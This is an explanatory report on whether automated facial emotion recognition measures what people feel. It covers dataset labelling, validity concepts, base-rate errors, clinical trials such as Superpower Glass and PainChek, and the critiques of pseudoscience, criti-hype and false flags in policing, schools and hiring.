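# Emotion Recognition and the Inference of Intent: How Weak Validity Affects Both Benefit and Misuse

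## What emotion recognition measures and what makes a measurement valid

Emotion recognition is the automated inference of a person's emotional state from the face, voice, body or text. It is part of affective computing, a branch of computer science concerned with human emotion. Most of the dispute concerns the face, so in this report the term means recognition from faces unless otherwise stated. Organisations have deployed or tested such software for surveillance, hiring, clinical diagnosis and market research, according to *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, an Association for Psychological Science press release on a large review of the science. The review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), describes how people outside computing also rely on the idea that faces reveal emotion. Autism researchers test how well people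 match faces to emotion words, jurors look for remorse in a defendant's face, and agents of the FBI and the US airport security agency learned to read expressions to stop terrorists.

This range of purposes makes emotion recognition a dual-use capability, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A clinic could look for unspoken distress with the same program that police use on a crowd. Misuse means using the capability to control, exploit or wrong people, whether or not the program works as claimed. Both the hopes and the fears about emotion recognition tend to assume that it detects what people feel. Whether it does depends on what the program's output measures.

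### From a camera image to "angry, 87%"

Suppose a camera in a railway station photographs a stranger and the software returns "angry, 87%". The software starts with ordinary image processing, for which *Facial Expression Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a standard sequence. The program finds the face, locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, aligns the face so that those landmarks are in standard positions, and corrects the lighting. The resulting image can be very small. In one widely used dataset, each face is a greyscale image of 48 by 48 pixels.

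Many emotion recognition programs use the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. FACS breaks an expression down into numbered action units, each a visible movement of one facial muscle or muscle group. Action unit 4 lowers the brow, 5 raises the upper eyelid, 7 tightens the lids and 23 tightens the lips. Together, these four form the expression that Ekman's tradition proposes for anger, roughly a scowl. Human coders need weeks of training to score the units consistently. As Barrett and colleagues point out, FACS only describes movements, so a coder who records units 4, 5, 7 and 23 has made no claim about anger.

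The claim about anger arises when the software translates facial movements into emotions. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova, 2026) describes how FaceReader, a program common in psychological research, does this. Version 8 detects 20 of the 46 action units and uses them to assign six emotions and a neutral state, and to score how pleasant and how intense the state is overall. The translation relies on basic emotion theory, which holds that each of a small set of emotions has a characteristic expression shared by all humans.

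Other programs skip the named movements. Engineers train a neural network on many thousands of face images, each labelled with an emotion, until its outputs match the labels. During training the network forms its own numerical features, which need not correspond to anything a FACS coder would recognise. A program can also include both approaches. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) presents a free toolkit in which a single model estimates landmarks, action units, gaze direction and emotion.

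A typical network computes a raw score for every emotion on its list and rescales the scores so that they add up to 100%. "Angry, 87%" means that anger received 87% of that total. Nothing in the procedure supports reading the figure as an 87% chance that the stranger is angry. Even if the developers had calibrated the scores perfectly, this one would mean only that 87% of the images with the same score for anger are labeled "angry" in the dataset. AWS's *Emotion*, a reference page for Amazon's Rekognition image service, lists ANGRY among the possible outputs, with a confidence from 0 to 100, and warns that the prediction "is not a determination of the person's internal emotional state".

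### Where the labels come from

Developers call the labels they treat as correct the "ground truth". In older datasets, the label records which expression a person was told to make. JAFFE, a dataset from 1998, contains pictures of ten Japanese women performing six expressions on request, so a picture labelled "angry" shows a woman who was asked to look angry.

Posed collections are small, and in the 2010s researchers turned to the web. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013) describes how two of them built FER-2013, the dataset with the 48-pixel faces. They combined 184 emotion keywords, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for age, gender and ethnicity to make nearly 600 image searches, then had people throw out the results that looked wrong, which left 35,887 images. When people tried to label the finished set, they matched its labels only about 65% of the time. *Training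 Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016) reports that a team found those labels too inaccurate and had the images re-tagged. Each face went to ten paid or volunteer taggers, who each had to choose exactly one of eight words: neutral, happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust, fear or contempt. To check quality, the team assumed that the majority choice was a good approximation to the "ground truth".

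The labels treated as truth are therefore decided by a vote among raters, and the answers available to them affect the result. In an opinion piece for Scientific American, *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the 2019 review, criticizes a more recent project that trained a system on more than six million videos. Its raters could answer only with emotion words, such as "angry" but not "scowling", so every description of a movement was recorded as a description of a feeling.

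Many facial images collected from the web are posed, although they are supposed to be more natural than studio photographs. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, drew about 380 images from each of two leading "in-the-wild" datasets and judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed. These figures are rough because the judgments relied on clues such as a recognisable film actor, a plain studio background, or a smile without raised cheeks, and people can raise their cheeks on purpose. Khan and Stinson also sampled each emotion equally, although happy faces dominate both datasets, so the percentages do not apply to the datasets as a whole. Still, these limitations are unlikely to fully explain the large minority of posed images in data that developers treat as spontaneous.

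The raters don't agree with each other very well either. In *AffectNet* (2017), two annotators labeled the same 36,000 images and chose the same category for 60.7% of them. The survey *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) attributes such disagreement to the annotator, the cultural context, how much of the scene is visible, and which list of emotions the project used.

A model's "accuracy" is therefore its rate of agreement with the labels people gave the faces. One of the models that Khan and Stinson examined has a published accuracy of 66.29% on AffectNet, which is higher than the rate at which AffectNet's own annotators agreed with each other. (The comparison is loose, since the two figures rest on different images and probably on different category lists.) A model can exceed the annotators' rate without any information about feelings, because it only has to predict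 how people tend to label a face. There is also no obvious way to check the labels independently. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) relabelled AffectNet with mixtures of emotions, but found it complicated to measure the new labels' validity "as there is no ground-truth", and so asked more people what they saw in the faces.

### What would make the score valid

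Psychologists use the term "construct" for a quality that nobody can observe directly and that a measurement is meant to capture. A pupil's mathematical ability is a construct because teachers can see the pupil's answers but not the ability itself. Anger and the intent to deceive are constructs too.

Reliability is the consistency of a score across repeats or raters. A reliable measurement can still be wrong, as when a bathroom scale reads three kilos too high every morning. Software is largely consistent across repeats because the same program normally returns the same score for the same image. Human raters can be less consistent. In *Chehre* (2026), 1,242 participants at a North American university picked the best label for short videos of expressions, and their agreement was 0.305, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

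Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is said to measure. If children who arrived in the country last month take a mathematics test made up of long word problems, their marks will mostly reflect how well they read the language. The test may be perfectly reliable but lack construct validity for these children, while working well enough for their classmates.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts a specific observable outcome, whatever the score means. A lender can use a credit score that predicts missed payments without a theory of financial responsibility. Emotion software can also have criterion validity. Shepelenko and colleagues showed 88 people pictures of dogs and let them donate to charity. People tended to give more when FaceReader registered more negative expressions. The association was stronger among the 45 participants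 without electrodes on their faces than among the 43 with them, a sign that such results depend on recording conditions. A charity that only wants to know which pictures raise money could use this correlation without knowing what people felt, but it could not assume that the correlation holds for a different audience or a different decision.

A study of the voice clearly shows the difference between reliability and construct validity. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) used 6,902 Italian recordings of speakers acting an assigned emotion, each judged by five listeners. Individual listeners named the intended emotion 66.4% of the time. The best model scored 0.825 when the target was the emotion the speaker had been told to act, and 0.746 when the target was the listeners' most popular choice. Both scores describe the software's accuracy,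 but for different constructs, and neither concerns what the speakers felt while recording. Greater agreement among listeners would not help, because even a panel in perfect agreement could be judging something other than what the user wants to measure.

For faces, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, sort the research into three questions that people regularly confuse:

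- What faces do people make when they feel something? This is a question about the production of expressions, and answering it requires some independent evidence of the feeling, such as a self-report.
- How accurately do observers infer the feeling behind a face? This also needs evidence of the feeling, which researchers then compare with the observer's guess.
- How do observers respond to the look of a face? Here the feeling behind it drops out altogether. If most people call a picture angry, that is a finding about the people looking.

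Posed pictures can only show how observers respond, because the people pictured had no feeling for observers to identify correctly. Yet researchers have often reported "recognition accuracy" from them as though it measured insight into other people's emotions. Dawel and colleagues propose calling it "consensus" instead, and note that emoticons also produce high consensus. They also had people rate the four sets of pictures that dominate the field. On average across the sets, raters saw about 68% of the anger pictures as faked, compared with 7% of the happy ones.

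Observers' consensus about a face can affect decisions even when it is wrong. Dawel and colleagues give the example of trustworthiness. People are bad at telling from a face who can be trusted, but their impressions still influence elections and criminal sentences. Similarly, software trained on raters' labels predicts how observers would respond to a person's face, while its buyers usually want to know how that person feels.

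Adams and Weisbuch (2026) go further in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*. They argue that the standard picture sets have only face validity, meaning that they look right to the people inspecting them. They add that going back to FACS does not solve this, because researchers validated the link between action units and emotions by asking people to name the emotion in the picture. They also find little evidence that a face people label "angry" predicts what that person will do next. If they are right, criterion validity is mostly missing as well, and a vendor would have to collect evidence for each outcome it promises to predict.

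### From a scowl back to anger

Even if software detected scowls perfectly, inferring anger from a scowl would still require a reverse inference, which is reasoning from an observed sign back to the state that may have caused it. The sign is a poor guide if the state often occurs without it, or if the sign often occurs without the state. The state's base rate, or how common it is, matters just as much and is easier to forget.

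In the Association for Psychological Science's release, Barrett says that people scowl in approximately 25% of the episodes in which they are angry. (Researchers who study faces also call this share "reliability", which is different from reliability in the sense of a score's consistency.) Suppose, for illustration, that people are angry 10% of the time, and that they scowl in 10% of the moments when they are not angry, because they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

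Now take 1,000 moments. In 100 of them the person is angry, and 25 of those come with a scowl. In the other 900 the person is not angry, and 90 of those come with a scowl. That makes 115 scowls, of which 25 indicate anger:

$$p(\text{angry} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.10}{0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.10 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.025}{0.115} \approx 0.22$$

So about 22% of scowls come with anger. A scowl is informative, since it more than doubles the chance of anger from the starting figure of 10%, but anyone who treats every scowling person as angry will be wrong nearly four times in five. Each of these errors is a false positive, meaning that a person is flagged as having a state they don't have. The same rule misses 75 of the 100 angry moments because the person didn't scowl.

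The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In her later opinion piece, Barrett says people scowl about 35% of the time when angry, counting partial scowls, but this raises the result only from 22% to 28%. The base rate has a larger effect. If anger were present half the time, as it might be in a laboratory test with equal numbers of angry and calm faces, a scowl would indicate anger 71% of the time. In a crowd where 1% of people are angry, it would do so 2.5% of the time, even if people scowled at the same rates and the detector still identified every scowl correctly. How often people scowl when they are not angry also matters a great deal. Lowering that rate from 10% to 2% raises the original 22% to 58%. Researchers know least about this rate because, as Barrett and colleagues note, most published studies do not report it.

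### The assumption that helpers and controllers share

A firm might promise employers or clinics an app that spots people in distress, and a government might film the audience at a political speech to find hidden dissent. Both depend on the claim that the software's score shows what a person feels. If that claim is false, the app misses the desperate employee who smiles through meetings and flags one who is only squinting at a screen, while the government lists people as dissenters because they frown when they concentrate. Evidence that undermines the firm's claim also undermines the government's, at least where they use similar software on similar faces.

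The firm or the government could try to show criterion validity instead of relying on the sentence. The firm would have to show that its scores predict, say, a later diagnosis of depression, and the government would have to show that its scores predict who joins a protest. Success at one would be little evidence of success at the other.

People who agree that the evidence is weak still disagree about what follows from it. Some would use emotion recognition wherever tests have shown that it helps with a particular task. Others reply that an invalid measure still does harm, because an employer or a police officer can act on a wrong score as easily as on a right one. A third group thinks an accurate emotion reader would be more dangerous, since it would let its owner detect feelings that people can now keep to themselves.

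## The case for using emotion recognition where it has been tested

Many of the people who would keep emotion recognition agree with its critics about faces. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, peer-reviewed the study of six million videos that Barrett criticised. In Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, he says there is "no one-to-one mapping between facial expression and emotion". He also says that software could measure the severity of a patient's depression during a clinical interview, but could not pick out depressed people on the street. Both statements can be true if validity belongs to a particular use of a score and not to the software as a whole. Like the mathematics test that suits some children and not others, the software could give valid scores in a clinic but not in a railway station.

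Saif Mohammad, who studies emotion in language at the National Research Council Canada, develops this position in detail in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021), which sets out fifty considerations for people who build or use such systems. He says machines can never infer someone's true emotional state, but he thinks they can sometimes infer a small part of it, or what the person is trying to convey, well enough to be useful. He compares this to machine translation, which often produces usable text without understanding it, and sometimes produces harmful text.

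Mohammad's first condition is that developers should decide what the system is for, because "what is Sara feeling?", "what is Sara trying to convey?" and "what does Li think Sara is feeling?" are different tasks, and buyers often assume that an off-the-shelf program performs the one they have in mind. He also says the output should be one source of information among many for a human who makes the decision, and he trusts trends across large groups more than judgments about individuals. His argument gives only limited support to face-reading software, since he sees "little credible evidence" connecting facial expressions to internal emotions and is more optimistic about language.

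Defenders also point out that the alternative to software is usually a person, and people misread faces too. *FaceValue* (2026) reports that software can match or surpass untrained human judges on constrained benchmarks, but warns that this may not carry over to natural settings. If a benchmark's answers come from raters, a program that surpasses human judges has only predicted the raters' answers better than they did. Mohammad adds that machines affect people on a scale that individuals rarely can, so a program's mistakes affect more people than a nurse's.

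*FaceValue* describes a use that avoids much of this difficulty. It is an overlay for video meetings that shows each participant only the software's reading of their own face. People know better than any program whether they are angry, but they may not know that they look angry. Software trained on raters' labels is suited to telling them that.

The remaining argument is that a score that predicts an outcome can be worth using, even if nobody agrees on a theory of emotion. This is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it differs a lot between uses.

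### Glasses for autistic children

Superpower Glass is software for Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small camera and display. When a child wears the glasses, the camera films other people's faces, and the software detects their expressions and gives the child social cues. Catalin Voss and colleagues at Stanford University tested it in a randomised trial of 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12, as Medical Xpress reported in *Digital intervention ups socialization in children with autism* (2019). All the children were already receiving behavioural therapy, and 40 also got the glasses. Their families were supposed to hold 20-minute sessions with the glasses four times a week for six weeks.

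The children with glasses gained 4.58 points more than the others (p = .005) on the socialisation part of the Vineland scales, a standard measure of everyday functioning. The Vineland's standard deviation in the general population is 15, so the gain is about 0.3 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise, as the published figures imply a plausible range of roughly 1.4 to 7.8 points. Children with glasses also improved more on the three other main measures, but not by enough to meet the stricter significance threshold the team used because it was testing four outcomes. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Superpower Glass Improves Socialization in Children with Autism* adds that families used the glasses on only about half the recommended number of days.

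This is real evidence of benefit from a randomised trial, which is rare in this field. But the control group had no dummy device, so the parents, whose answers determine the Vineland score, almost certainly knew whether their child had been wearing the glasses. The children with glasses also had extra sessions of structured family time. Some of the researchers had financial ties to Cognoa, the company that licensed the device.

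Even if the whole gain is real, it may not come from emotion recognition. The glasses also encourage children to look at faces, and the Stanford team acknowledged that either feature, or both, could explain the result. One finding hints that the encouragement to look at faces was responsible. According to HealthExec's *AI-driven wearable acts as social guide for children with autism*, one of the measures that missed the threshold was a game testing how well a child can label emotions, the skill that the emotion cues should have improved most directly. This is only a hint, because a trial this small could easily miss a modest improvement. In an earlier pilot without a control group, *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, 12 of 14 families said that their child made more eye contact.

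Other glasses only direct attention. *The Effectiveness of an Augmented Reality-Based Early Intervention Program Using Interactive Games* describes an app that finds a face in front of the wearer and guides their gaze to it. A 13-year-old who used it for sixteen ten-minute sessions improved on measures of social motivation and social cognition, though a single case can't establish much.

The Stanford group tried to separate the two explanations. Its trial registration, *Investigation of Mechanisms of Action in Superpower Glass*, describes a plan to give each family one of two versions of the software for four weeks. One version was aimed at engagement with faces and the other at emotion recognition. The group expected both to help. COVID-19 ended the trial after 20 participants had enrolled, and the registration contains no results.

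Even if the emotion cues do help, the software would not need to detect what anyone feels. A child who wants to know what other people would call a face needs the consensus label, which raters provide. The danger is that the child learns a rule such as "a scowl means anger", which was wrong nearly four times in five in the illustration above.

A more recent study of training also found a benefit. In *Assessing the effectiveness of multi-session online emotion recognition training in autistic adults*, Reed, Bastiani and colleagues (2025) gave 184 adults who identified as autistic either real or sham training, in four sessions over two weeks. By the fourth session, the group with real training was more accurate at recognising facial emotions. The sham group makes this a better-controlled experiment than the one with the glasses, but its outcome is narrower. It is also not evidence for automated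 detection, because a training task can use pictures that are already labelled, without software that detects emotion in a stranger's face.

### Pain in people who cannot report it

The need for emotion recognition is clearest in dementia care. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* cites a review of 25 nursing-home studies in which between 10% and 80% of people with dementia had significant pain, and another review that linked dementia to fewer prescriptions for painkillers. People who can't describe their pain may become agitated or aggressive instead, and staff may then give them antipsychotic drugs. Carers can watch for signs of pain, but *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* notes that human observation introduces bias and takes a lot of time. A tool could therefore improve on current practice without being very accurate.

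PainChek, an Australian smartphone app, is the most widely used attempt. It scans the face for three seconds and looks for nine action units associated with pain. A carer then goes through a checklist of 33 other signs, such as particular sounds and movements. Each sign present adds one point, for a maximum of 42, and the app reports no pain (0–6), mild pain (7–11), moderate pain (12–15) or severe pain (16 and above).

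Under this scoring, PainChek's rating depends little on the camera. A face with all nine signs scores nine points, so facial analysis alone cannot produce a rating above "mild". But the carer's checklist alone can produce a "severe" rating, without any facial signs. If PainChek works, that may be mostly because the checklist is well organised.

*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the app on 103 residents of US nursing homes with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. One rater used PainChek and another used the Abbey Pain Scale, an established checklist, and neither knew the other's result. The raters agreed in 92.7% of cases for no pain, 69.1% for mild, 75% for moderate and 83.3% for severe pain. Two of the five authors work for PainChek.

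The Abbey scale is itself an observer's judgment, so agreement with it does not prove that either tool detects pain. Comparing the two scales also cannot show that residents end up in less pain, which is the benefit that matters. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* draws on more than 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 residents, but such widespread use does not show that benefit either.

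Of the uses in this section, pain assessment comes closest to what critics object to. Pain is a feeling, and inferring it from a tightened eyelid is the same kind of reverse inference as inferring anger from a scowl. Pain is not usually listed as a basic emotion, however, and *Identification of technology-based models and efficacy of digital-based pain facial expression assessment*, a favourable 2025 review of tools for children, distinguishes expressions of pain from those of sadness or anger.

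Pain also has an advantage over anger, because researchers can cause it in volunteers and control its strength. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* describes a 2022 test on recordings of people exposed to painful heat. The best model distinguished the strongest heat from no pain with 73.2% accuracy, where guessing would achieve about 50% if both were equally common. So faces carry some information about pain. But the model was wrong in more than a quarter of cases, even though this was the easiest contrast in the data.

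### Depression in an interview and drowsiness at the wheel

Cohn's distinction between the clinic and the street makes sense statistically. If a program flagged 80% of depressed people and 20% of everyone else, 80% of its flags would be correct in a clinic where half the patients are depressed, but only about 17% would be correct on a street where 5% of people are depressed. An interview also standardises the setting, since the patient sits in front of a camera and answers similar questions at each visit.

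The criterion would be the severity rating that a clinician gives after the interview. Software could try to predict it from how much the patient smiles or how slowly they move. This wouldn't require reading a momentary emotion, because depression lasts for weeks and slowed movement is a recognised symptom. It is less clear what the prediction would add when a clinician is already in the room. Monitoring patients between appointments would be more useful, but using a phone camera at home would need its own evidence because the setting is different. Cohn's remark that "we could measure severity" is an expert's judgment of what is possible, which is weaker evidence than a trial.

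Drowsiness monitoring depends even less on recognizing emotion. A dashboard camera tracks the driver's eyelids and gaze, and warns them when their eyes stay closed for too long. Researchers can use a simulator to check whether the warnings match drifting out of lane or late braking. They don't need to know what a drowsy face expresses, because a driver with closed eyes can't see the road whatever they feel. This is a good argument for some cameras that watch faces, but not for emotion recognition. A carmaker that used the same camera to warn of "angry" drivers would have to test that feature separately.

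### When the setting changes

The main objection to relying on prediction alone is that a predictor can stop working when the setting or the population changes, and nobody will know why. *Facial expression recognition for emotion perception*, a 2026 review, includes an example from patients recovering from surgery. Head posture and the positions of facial landmarks predicted severe pain better than the action units did, with a score of 0.85 to 0.96. (This score is the chance that a randomly chosen patient in severe pain ranks above one who is not, so 0.5 is guessing.)

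This result supports the program's criterion validity, but it is unclear why head posture predicts pain. Patients in severe pain may hold their heads still. Or the most painful operations may have left patients lying in a particular position, in which case the program might fail on a ward that treats other conditions while still returning confident scores. With drowsiness, by contrast, engineers understand how the sign is connected to the danger, so they can anticipate that dark glasses will cause errors.

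*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) took the PainChek app from care homes to a new setting, testing it on 63 patients with dementia in two London hospitals. Its scores correlated strongly with those from PAINAD, another observer-rated scale, after patients had moved (0.79), but only moderately at rest (0.53). The correlation at rest was higher with the Abbey scale (0.76), as Sampson and colleagues would expect, because it and PainChek are based on similar concepts.

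They conclude that PainChek is valid and reliable in hospitals, but their figures give some reason for caution. With patients at rest, PAINAD indicated pain in 40% of assessments, the Abbey scale in 43%, and PainChek in only 14%. PainChek's cut-offs may be too high for these patients, or the other scales may mistake other kinds of discomfort for pain. The study can't show which, because most of the patients could not reliably say whether they were in pain.

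The change of setting also affected the checklist. Six items require knowledge of the patient's behaviour over the previous week, which care-home staff usually have and hospital staff often don't. When Sampson and colleagues removed those items, agreement between two people using the app improved slightly. The researchers could guess in advance what might go wrong by reading the checklist, which they couldn't have done by inspecting the features inside a neural network.

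A product can also make one distinction well and another poorly. Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026), in *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, tested a commercial program that clinics already use. They asked 40 healthy young adults in Japan to make positive, neutral and negative faces. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the program scored 0.83 for telling positive from neutral faces, but 0.15 for telling negative from neutral ones, which was not clearly better than chance. A clinic looking for distress needs to tell negative from neutral faces. The study also tested only deliberate expressions made in a quiet laboratory.

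The same experiment shows why user satisfaction is a poor substitute for validation. Participants rated how well the program's result matched the negative emotion they had meant to express, and 85% of the ratings were favourable, but people may just have accepted the answer on the screen.

### What it costs to validate each use

Defenders can accept all of this and reply that developers should validate the software again for each use. Yoshihara and colleagues ran such a test with 40 volunteers, taking about 50 minutes per person, and found a serious weakness. Because a test can be this small and quick, clinics have little excuse for buying an untested product. But a pilot with healthy volunteers can only rule a use out, and showing that a tool works for patients takes much longer.

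Sampson and colleagues approached 142 patients for their hospital study and enrolled 63. They started in August 2019, stopped for more than two years because of the pandemic, and published in 2025. The US study of PainChek covered five nursing homes over 16 weeks, with up to ten paired assessments per patient, according to Gray's *PainChek® secures FDA De Novo Clearance with clinical management from Donawa Lifescience*. In Stockhead's *More pain, more gain*, PainChek's chief executive says the company agreed its targets with the US regulator a year before meeting them, and "that's why it took so long". The regulator's review then took another ten months, from December 2024 to October 2025, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN240073*.

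The FDA, the US regulator, authorised the app only to help trained staff assess non-verbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia, not as a stand-alone test. The authorisation would not cover most of the London patients, because 69% of them lived in their own homes. It also does not cover infants or patients in intensive care.

Validating each use also requires someone to decide what counts as a new use. A different country probably counts, and a different ward, a new camera or a software update might. If every small change requires a new study, few developers could afford to continue, but if only large changes do, some failures will go unnoticed until they hurt someone. Knowing why a score works would help to decide which changes matter, so criterion validity depends on construct validity more than its defenders suggest.

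Companies that sell general-purpose emotion scores have a harder time validating them, because they often don't know what their customers will use the scores for. Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from its Azure Face service in 2022, and *FaceValue* connects that decision to concerns about privacy and bias. When companies keep selling these scores, most of the validation is left to the buyer. A hospital can compare a pain score with other pain scales, and a carmaker can count lane departures. But an employer who wants to know whether an applicant is sincere, or a police force that wants to find hostility in a crowd, has no comparable outcome to check the score against when making a decision.

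## The case that an invalid measure does harm anyway

An employer who cannot check an applicant's sincerity score can still reject the applicant because of it. Many critics of emotion recognition think the software doesn't do what its sellers advertise, and that the main danger is that organisations harm people by acting on its results anyway.

### Whether it works comes before whether it is fair

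In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make this argument about AI in general. They say that AI systems in use often do not work, but that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to assume they do. People who make this mistake ask how to deploy a system ethically without first asking "whether a given system functions, or provides any benefits at all".

Suppose a company sells a camera that rates how enthusiastic job applicants are. An auditor confirms that it is wrong equally often about men and women, the applicants sign consent forms, and the company encrypts the recordings. None of this shows that the camera measures enthusiasm, since a coin toss would pass the same audit. Fixing a bias can even make this harder to notice. If the company retrains its software on more varied faces, the scores may match raters' labels equally well for every group and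 still measure enthusiasm poorly.

Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, finds this mistake in the US federal employment regulator's guidance on hiring software. In 2024, the guidance addressed bias but not whether the software predicts what it is supposed to predict, although that question is already part of US discrimination law.

### A hurdle or a wall

Sharma writes mainly about "Impossible AI", meaning systems that are said to perform a task that nobody can ever achieve. The idea comes from Raji and colleagues, who describe tasks for which "no specific AI developed for the task can ever possibly work". Emotion recognition is one of Sharma's standard examples.

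An impossible task differs from one that engineers haven't solved yet. Detecting a scowl in poor light is at worst unsolved, because better cameras and more training images would help, and anyone can check the program's progress by looking at the pictures. No improvement to the software helps with an impossible task, because the information isn't there to find. Sharma says many people in research and industry look at the evidence against emotion recognition and see "a hurdle, not a wall".

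The reasons for calling a task impossible vary. Sharma says that criminality is not a valid human trait, so a program has nothing to detect. Sexual orientation is real, but Sharma argues that nobody can map it onto physical features. The argument is harder to make for emotion, because anger exists and sometimes shows on the face. The claim has to be that the connection is too loose for anyone to tell from a face alone what someone feels. Barrett's figures give this some support. If people do not scowl in 65% to 75% of episodes of anger, and show no other visible sign instead, even a perfect camera would miss most anger.

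Birhane (2021) takes the most sweeping position and claims in *Automating Ambiguity* that predicting complex behaviour with precision is "impossible in principle". Birhane argues that human behaviour is ambiguous and keeps changing with its context, while a program that classifies people has to reduce it to a single representation.

### The charge of pseudoscience

Physiognomy is the practice of inferring people's character from their bodies, mainly their faces. Its followers used it for centuries to justify slavery, forced sterilisation and racial hierarchies. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) argues that machine learning has revived physiognomy and given it an air of objectivity.

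One of their cases is a study by Wu and Zhang, who trained a network to distinguish convicted criminals from other Chinese men by their ID photographs. It was right 89.5% of the time. But the dataset contained fewer than 2,000 photographs, and in the few that Wu and Zhang published, the convicts looked gloomy and wore black T-shirts, while the other men smiled and wore white collars. The network may have learned little more than these differences in expression and clothing.

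Andrews and colleagues do not dispute the accuracy figure. They say that any large collection of photographs contains patterns, and that high accuracy shows only that the network has found one, not what caused it. Where people supplied the labels, the network predicts those people's judgments, just as a network trained on an emotion dataset predicts the judgments of its raters.

They connect this to harm by pointing out that anyone who acts on a program's output also acts on a theory of what caused it. They imagine a woman who arrives at a hospital with nausea, sweating, a tight chest and pain in her jaw and back. A program trained on past diagnoses suggests anxiety, and the doctors send her home with a sedative. Her symptoms are typical of a heart attack in women, which doctors have often mistaken for a psychiatric problem. The program has found a real pattern in the records, but the patient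 is in danger because everyone has misunderstood what it means.

The charge of physiognomy fits emotion recognition only partly. The eighteenth-century definition that Andrews and colleagues quote excludes "all temporary signs of emotions", and most of their cases concern lasting traits. A scowl is something a person does, and it is at least some evidence of anger, whereas the shape of a nose is no evidence of spite. But Andrews and colleagues do include "interior states" among what software infers by physiognomic reasoning, and their criticism clearly applies to a vendor who treats agreement with raters as proof that faces reveal feelings. The Skeptic's *Machine learning without critical thinking only encourages tech pseudoscience* (2026) repeats the charge and partly blames researchers who ask what they can do with a new tool but never whether it suits the problem.

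### Criti-hype

If the software doesn't work, critics who describe it as powerful are helping to sell it. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, calls this "criti-hype", or "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Belshaw, *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*). Belshaw quotes it when discussing the claim that Meta has become amazingly good at making people buy things. Meta's chief executive promotes that idea to investors, so a critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating the company's pitch.

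Sharma gives the example of Jeff Merkley, a US senator who supposedly worried that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. Sharma thinks such a worry could lead Congress to ban the software at protests but leave job applicants and criminal suspects unprotected. The worry would also support the sellers' claim that their products can read emotions, and encourage other customers to buy them.

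Sharma seems to have attributed the prediction about dissidents to the wrong person. The cited page, Office of Senator Merkley's *Facial recognition deployments with lax regulation under scrutiny worldwide* (2021), is a news article reposted on his website. The prediction in it comes from OpenGlobalRights, a civil liberties organisation, which was writing about North Korea. Merkley himself warns in the article that governments can use technology to control populations and suppress free expression, which could be true even if no program can read an emotion.

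The concept still applies after the correction, because OpenGlobalRights did suggest that spotting dissidents in a crowd might become "extremely easy". But a warning about what an accurate emotion reader would do is criti-hype only if it implies that today's products are accurate, or soon will be. Sharma advises concentrating on "actual agonies", the harm that existing products do, instead of "wishful worries" about products that exist only in advertisements.

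### Wrong flags

The most direct harm comes from false positives. *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), an investigation of the Chinese market by the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, describes police who use emotion recognition to identify "suspicious" people, schools that use it to monitor pupils' attention, and companies that use it to decide who can borrow money. A pupil whom the software wrongly calls inattentive has no obvious way to prove otherwise.

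Suppose, for illustration, that classroom software flags 5% of pupils in every lesson, whatever they are actually doing. If the errors fell at random, a pupil with 30 lessons a week would have a good chance of getting at least one false flag each week:

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

The errors would probably not be random, because software tends to treat the same face in the same way. A pupil who looks bored when relaxed might be flagged in nearly every lesson, and the teacher could easily mistake thirty matching results for strong evidence. When a measure is reliable but not valid, its errors fall repeatedly on the same people, who may include those with neurological or psychological conditions. ARTICLE 19 notes that some firms claim to detect such conditions from facial expressions but do not consider how the same conditions might affect the emotion scores they produce in classrooms.

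Chatham House, a London think tank, gives another reason to expect the harm to fall unevenly. Institutions are more likely to use unproven AI on people with little political influence, such as welfare claimants or public housing residents, who are less able to get it stopped.

Some hiring products have had very little evidence behind them. The Next Web's *What facial recognition and the racist pseudoscience of phrenology have in common* (2021) reports that several start-ups were offering employers AI that draws conclusions from people's appearance. Andrews and colleagues describe a lie detector for remote job interviews whose developers reported high accuracy after testing it on four people, which is almost no evidence of how it would perform on anyone else. HireVue, a large American provider of video interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, because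 its own research found that this no longer added much to what software could predict from their words. Applicants rarely learn why an employer rejected them, so it is hard to know how many have lost jobs because of such scores.

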